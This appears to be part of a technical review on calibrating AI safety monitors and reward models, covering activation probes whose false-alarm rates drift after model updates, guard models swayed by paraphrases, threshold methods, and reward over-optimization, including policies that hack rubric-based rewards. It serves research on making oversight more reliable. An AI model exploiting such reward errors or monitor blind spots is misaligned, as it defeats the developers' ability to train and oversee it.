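An activation monitor's alarm rate can also change when the prompts stay the same, because a new version of the model produces different activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained monitors on one version of a model, set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and ran the same monitors on the next version with the thresholds unchanged. They studied 16 updates to public models in 18 tests.

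The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the study can't show why the first group did so much worse. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

The ranking of scores barely changed, and AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. A developer who checked only AUROC would have found nothing wrong. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, adding 1.3 standard deviations to every one raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%, and AUROC stays the same if harmful scores rise by the same amount.

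Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that quantization left most monitors largely intact, while fine-tuning often made them unreliable, and recommended checking monitors again after any change to a model's weights. But Duan judged reliability mainly by ranking and did not measure the false-alarm rate at a frozen threshold, so a monitor that passed could still have started to raise too many alarms.

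Shire and Kim's check for this problem needs no new labels:

1. Keep the harmless prompts that set the original threshold.
2. Run them through the updated model and score them with the old monitor.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the new scores.
4. Use these to estimate what share of harmless prompts will now exceed the threshold.

Across different layers of the models in the first group, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly left 90% of the other cases unflagged. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much.

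A simple repair is to set a new threshold on the same stored prompts or on fresh harmless ones. This brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first group. A more elaborate repair, which maps the new activations back onto the old ones, kept the ranking but often left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5.

Resetting a threshold on stored prompts restores the intended alarm rate only if those prompts still resemble the monitor's traffic. If a developer resets the threshold on Dolly prompts after an update, the monitor will again flag 5% of Dolly prompts, but it may still flag 20% of real users' messages. The reset also doesn't measure how many harmful cases the monitor still catches, because measuring that requires harmful examples.

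### Guard models

Guard models are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe and give a probability. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that these probabilities were poorly calibrated. They point out that temperature scaling needs labelled validation data, which may not exist for real users' messages or for responses from unfamiliar models.

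One alternative is contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard an input without content, such as "N/A", and rescales its probabilities so that this input gets equal probabilities of being safe and unsafe. With two labels, this subtracts the same constant from the log-odds of every input. It can remove a general bias towards one label, but it uses no information about how often the guard is right.

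Guard models can also change their classification when a harmless response is reworded. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe a guard that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. They tested six open guard models on sets of paraphrases. Among responses that a guard had rated at least 75% likely to be safe, between 0.06% and 0.80% had at least one paraphrase that it classified as unsafe. Though small, this share could use up much of a 0.1% false-alarm budget.

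Their remedy is to train the guard to give every paraphrase of a response the same score. They take that target score from the middle of the paraphrases' scores or towards one end, depending on how skewed the scores are. This reduced expected calibration error by up to 40%, although the training didn't aim at calibration and used no human labels. Unlike a global correction, the training can change the order of the scores, because it moves different responses by different amounts.

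### What rescaling can and cannot change

Recalibrating a monitor's scores with one strictly increasing formula cannot improve its alarms more than moving the threshold would, because the formula keeps the cases in the same order. If the developer applies temperature scaling with T = 2 but leaves the threshold at 0.9, only cases with an original score above 0.988 trigger alarms. This reduces false alarms, but raising the threshold to 0.988 without rescaling the scores would have the same effect.

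Pinneri and Louizos report that temperature scaling made the guard model ShieldGemma more consistent. Among responses with ambiguous scores, defined as those between 0.25 and 0.75, the share with a paraphrase on the other side of 0.5 fell from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling can't move any score across 0.5, so it can't have changed which responses had such a paraphrase. The share probably fell because scaling changed which responses counted as ambiguous.

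Calibrated probabilities are still useful for planning how many cases to review. Suppose a team reviews the 200 highest-scoring messages each day, and the calibrated probabilities of harm for those messages average 15%. The team can expect about 30 of them to be harmful. If the next 200 average 2%, reviewing those too would find only about four more. Uncalibrated scores would put the messages in the same order but wouldn't show where further review stops being worthwhile.

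Calibration also matters when several monitors share one review queue. If one monitor's score of 0.9 means a 30% chance of harm and another's score of 0.7 means a 50% chance, reviewers should see the second case first. Correcting each monitor separately puts their scores on the same scale and can change which cases people review. False alarms also add up, so two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless cases can together flag up to 2%.

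A calibrated score can still take too few values for a threshold to give the intended alarm rate. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) studied scores that decide which of a language model's answers need human review. Two methods that asked the model to rate its answers had an ECE of only 0.07, but they produced just 8 and 13 different values across 10,705 answers. The method that best separated right answers from wrong ones had an ECE of 0.22. The study used one small model and mostly one set of questions, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. Tied scores are a general problem, though. If 3% of harmless cases share a monitor's highest score, a threshold can only flag all of them or none, so no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

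### Methods that decline to set a threshold

When there is too little calibration data to support a false-alarm budget, some methods set no finite threshold. In Gao's test of web tasks, the calibration data had only 23 independent negative cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget or the 59 needed for a 5% budget. The method set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero would look like a success.

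Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter method, Learn then Test, for monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail. The user sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time. The method then tests possible thresholds on calibration data and keeps only those that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If none qualifies, it returns no threshold.

The method was tested in 14 runs, each of which held some tasks back as unfamiliar. For false-alarm targets between 15% and 50%, it set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the runs, depending on the target. When it did set one, the false-alarm rate on new attempts at familiar tasks was always within the target. A conformal method always set a threshold but met the target in only 57–71% of runs.

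This comparison makes the conformal method look worse than it is. Its guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so some individual runs should exceed the target even when the method works correctly. Its results also include the difficult runs in which Learn then Test declined.

Neither method guarantees the false-alarm target on unfamiliar tasks. Learn then Test met it in 40–86% of the runs where it set a threshold, while the conformal method met it in at most 21% of all runs. Learn then Test's stricter thresholds apparently left more room for scores to change without missing the target, but they still failed often. Gao's AgentDojo monitor had likewise passed the check for sufficient data before its false-alarm rate reached 18.67%.

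If the method declines to set a threshold, the developer can collect more harmless cases, accept a larger budget, or use a monitor that better separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Until then, the monitor provides no protection, so the system needs another safeguard.

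## Does a reward model stay calibrated as the policy it trains changes?

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that language model, called the policy. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the policy gradually stops writing answers like those in the reward model's calibration data. The reward model's own scores cause this shift, whereas the shifts described so far came from new users, tasks or models. Training also favours the answers whose scores are too high.

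### From scores to preferences

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after people have chosen the better answer in each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference between two answers' reward scores is the predicted log-odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 2.2 means a 90% chance, and the reward model is calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring answer in 90% of such pairs. The model should seldom be that confident, because annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of pairs (Coste, Anwar et al., *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023).

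Temperature scaling divides every score by T, so it also divides these log-odds by T. Platt scaling's constant is not useful here, because it would favour whichever answer the developer happened to label A.

Adding the same number to every answer's score does not change any preference probability, so a single score is not the log-odds of anything. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, treated single scores from one reward model as the log-odds that an answer was correct. The resulting probabilities averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

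### What temperature scaling does in training

Training methods often penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, π₀. With a penalty of strength β, the policy π maximizes:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the policy writes. It is zero if the policy has not changed. Dividing every reward by T gives:

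average reward / T − β × KL = (1/T) × (average reward − βT × KL)

The factor 1/T scales the whole expression without moving its maximum. Dividing rewards by T therefore has the same optimum as multiplying β by T. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the standard formula for that optimum:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt. The reward model correctly scores the ordinary answer 0 and the good answer 2, but it scores the third answer 5 when its true reward is −1. The table shows the optimal policy when β = 1.

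| | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Overrated answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Trained, T = 1 | 30% | 22% | 49% | −0.05 |
| Trained, T = 2 | 71% | 19% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Trained, T = 4 | 83% | 14% | 3% | 0.24 |
| Trained, T = 1, third score corrected to −1 | 57% | 42% | 0.2% | 0.85 |

A temperature of 2 limits the damage, but the overrated answer still becomes about ten times as common as it was at the start, while the good answer becomes only twice as common. Correcting the one wrong score helps almost three times as much as using the best temperature in the table.

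Some training methods remove even this benefit. The common version of GRPO described earlier divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, which removes any constant factor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies mostly without a penalty and rescaled the reward models' scores only afterwards. They expected that rescaling earlier would have made little or no difference, because the overall scale of the loss doesn't affect their optimizer.

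When they did vary the penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping training earlier. In tests by Coste and colleagues with 25% of the preference labels reversed, a penalty alone prevented the true reward from falling only at β = 0.2, and performance suffered significantly. To get the same effect starting from β = 0.01, a developer would need a temperature of 20, far higher than a typical calibration temperature.

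A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Dividing all the scores by T doesn't change which answer is picked, and neither does any other strictly increasing correction, even one that varies by prompt.

### Why errors at the top matter most

The highest-scoring of 64 independent answers falls, on average, at the 64/65 quantile of the policy's scores (about the 98.5th percentile). Only about eight of 500 calibration answers score higher than that. If people approve of 80% of such answers, an estimate of that rate from eight answers has a standard error of 14 percentage points. For the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers, a developer would need about 65,000 calibration answers to have eight above the corresponding quantile.

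Choosing the highest-scoring answer can also favor a flaw that is missing from the calibration data. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that always earns the top score from the reward model. A calibration set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of including none of these. Choosing the top-scoring answer would select a flawed one 6% of the time from 64 candidates and 63% of the time from 1,000.

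Penalized training also concentrates on the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues analyse a case in which true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model gives the right overall distribution of scores but may assign them to the wrong answers. Training then weights each score u in proportion to exp(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores receives 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%.

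Suppose the reward model is right about 98% of answers but swaps the scores of the worst 1% and the best 1%. The paper's formula implies an average true reward of 0.81 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.90 for a perfect reward model. At β = 0.01, the average is 0.36 instead of 0.99, which is worse than the untrained policy's 0.50. Dividing the rewards by 10 would bring the average back to 0.81, but any further increase in optimization would then be unsafe.

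### Reward over-optimization

Researchers use the term over-optimization when a policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, and a global correction can deal with one of them. If each score is the true reward plus independent noise, selecting high scores also selects lucky noise. When both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, the expected true reward is:

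score × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, the expected true reward is half the score, so dividing by 2 corrects the scores at every level. The best of 64 answers would have an average score of about 3.3 and an average true reward of about 1.7, in standard deviations of the true reward. But in this model a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so this noise can't explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always have been better in the training data, but stop being better beyond the lengths it covers.

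To measure the effect cheaply, they replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized against those. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and u and v for fitted constants, these formulas described the gain in true reward:

best of n: d(u − vd)

reinforcement learning: d(u − v ln d)

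The first formula peaks at d = u/(2v) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose it using data from up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of v, so policies could move further before quality fell. Policy size mattered less than they expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

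Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to each prompt, they prove that M comparisons allow a gain of at most:

σ √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit applies to any use of the comparisons, so rescaling the scores cannot raise it. More comparisons raise it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the part that depends on data by only 37%. In experiments over that range, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward for the smallest reward model. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. For best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, the result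 suggests increasing the number of candidates roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Newer studies have found over-optimization with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a test on difficult medical questions. The policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while its rubric reward score rose to 72%.

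Checking answers against the rubric more accurately does not solve this if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three strong language models to compare a medical model's answers before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. A judge could be perfectly calibrated on whether answers meet the rubric, and training on its scores could still make the policy's answers worse.

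Zhang and colleagues tried to make rubrics better at distinguishing between excellent answers, where selection matters most. They had a language model find differences between such answers and write new criteria based on those differences. On medical questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which may have contributed to the increase.

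### Calibration on new answers

A drop in the quality of the policy's answers shows that a reward model has failed but does not measure its calibration. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two shifts that can affect a reward model. The prompts may differ from those in the labelled data, and the answers come from the current policy instead of the starting one.

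LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested these shifts separately on a small reward model for English summaries. They translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
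| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

New answers did more harm than new prompts, which is worrying because training the policy changes its answers. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words. With a few changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original answers.

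The good result on heavily damaged text is not very reassuring. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that people may have no meaningful preference between two nonsensical summaries. A policy in training changes gradually and usually keeps writing fluent text, so the results on slightly altered text are probably more relevant. Even so, random word changes are a poor substitute for the changes that occur in training, because they are not selected for high scores.

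### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

The most direct remedy is to collect new preferences on the current policy's answers. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of v × d × ln k. But people have to label new answers in every round.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels with importance weights. Their method has four steps:

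1. Train the policy against the current reward model on 100,000 samples.
2. Give each labelled pair of answers, A and B, the weight π(A)π(B) / (π₀(A)π₀(B)), where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one.
3. Retrain the reward model with these weights.
4. Continue training the policy, but penalize its distance from where it is now instead of from where it started.

The weights are larger for old answers that the current policy would still write. Developers can calculate them from the two models' token probabilities instead of estimating them with a classifier. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the weighted reward model reaches the lowest loss possible for its design on the current policy's answers. An unweighted reward model generally does not reach that loss.

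On a summarization task, again judged by a gold reward model, a one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time after training with two rounds of reweighting. For a model from another family, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three percentage points.

Much of the improvement came from moving the penalty's reference point. In single runs, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with the reference point moved but the reward model not retrained, and 71.7% with the full method. The weights were nearly equal because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to reduce their variance. A pair with a weight of e¹⁰⁰ would then count only 1.1 times as much as a pair with a weight of 1. Their ablation does not include a reward model retrained with equal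 weights, so it can't show how much the weighting contributed. It also measures win rates, which may improve without better calibration.

### A judge that stayed close to the truth

The strongest evidence that a fixed correction can keep working during training comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor. Their reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that the answer to a maths problem is correct. The judge, a language model with 26 billion parameters, doesn't see the reference answer. They fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, froze it, and used the corrected probability to train Qwen3-1.7B. They chose a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward affected training.

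Training lasted 100 steps, with 256 answers per step. Over all 25,600 answers, the judge's ECE was 0.074, and its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's accuracy throughout. A second judge, which used the same underlying model but ordinary token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141. On a standard set of 500 problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the first judge. It reached 76.9% with the answer key as the reward and 72.8% with random rewards.

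This result shows that over-optimization isn't inevitable within a short run, but the test was easy in several ways. The policy was small, and the judge had about 15 times as many parameters. Judging whether a final answer is correct is also a narrower task than judging which answer people prefer. There was only one run for each reward, and 100 steps may be too few for problems to appear. In the medical rubric test, the true score was still rising at step 100, although steps in the two studies aren't equivalent.

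Calibration got worse on difficult problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but 17% were correct. The judge still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. A change in the base rate may explain much of the error, because 36% of the answers used for calibration were correct.

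They also tested the maths correction on other subjects, using answers from the same four models. The table gives ECE before and after the correction.

| Subject | First judge, before | First judge, after | Second judge, before | Second judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
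| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The same fitting procedure helped one judge and harmed the other on every subject, even though both had the same underlying model. On code, 100 labelled answers further reduced the first judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

### Correcting for length

Reward models often favour long answers, and correcting for length can change the ranking. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias by fitting a smooth curve of score against length to a large batch of answers, which requires no preference labels, and then subtract the curve's value from each score.

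Suppose a long answer scores 4.0 and a short one 3.2, which implies a 69% chance that people prefer the long one. If answers of those lengths average 3.5 and 2.0, subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 1.2, and the chance falls to 33%. Temperature scaling could not make this correction because it preserves the order of the scores.

The correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models. The researchers fitted the curve on the same answers they used to test it. They assume that long and short answers are equally good on average. If people ask for detail and longer answers provide it, the correction removes the reward for real quality along with the bias.

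A curve fitted before training may also become inaccurate as the policy's answers get longer. Huang and colleagues improved trained policies by correcting the scores of a fixed set of answers before training, so their result doesn't test whether the curve stays accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction in the training objective did not relieve over-optimization and might have made it worse. A policy prevented from exploiting length can still exploit other errors.

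The correction needed depends on the prompt as well as on length. *InfAlign* (2024) compared a reward model's scores with the rank order of 100 answers to each of ten prompts. The scores did not match the ranks for most prompts, and the size of the mismatch varied. A separate temperature for each prompt would act like a separate β, changing how strongly training alters the policy's answers to that prompt.

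### Ensembles that penalize disagreement

If several reward models give the same answer very different scores, at least some of them must be wrong. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose the five models score one answer 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another answer 2 each time. The first answer ranks higher by mean score, 2.6 to 2, even though only one model rates it highly. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 2 to 1. It also ranks higher under the variance penalty, because the first answer's variance of 10.24 lowers its score to −2.5 at λ = 0.5, while the second answer's score stays at 2.

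In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 candidates, both cautious rules prevented over-optimization even when 25% of the labels were reversed, but the mean did not prevent it under that condition. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but needed a small penalty of β = 0.01 to eliminate it. Using the lowest score can also penalize good answers that one model underrates.

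These methods detect only errors on which the models disagree. Five models with the same training data and the same pretrained starting point may all overrate long answers by similar amounts, and the variance between their scores would then be close to zero. Ensembles also take more memory and computing power than a single model, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a way to estimate uncertainty from one reward model.
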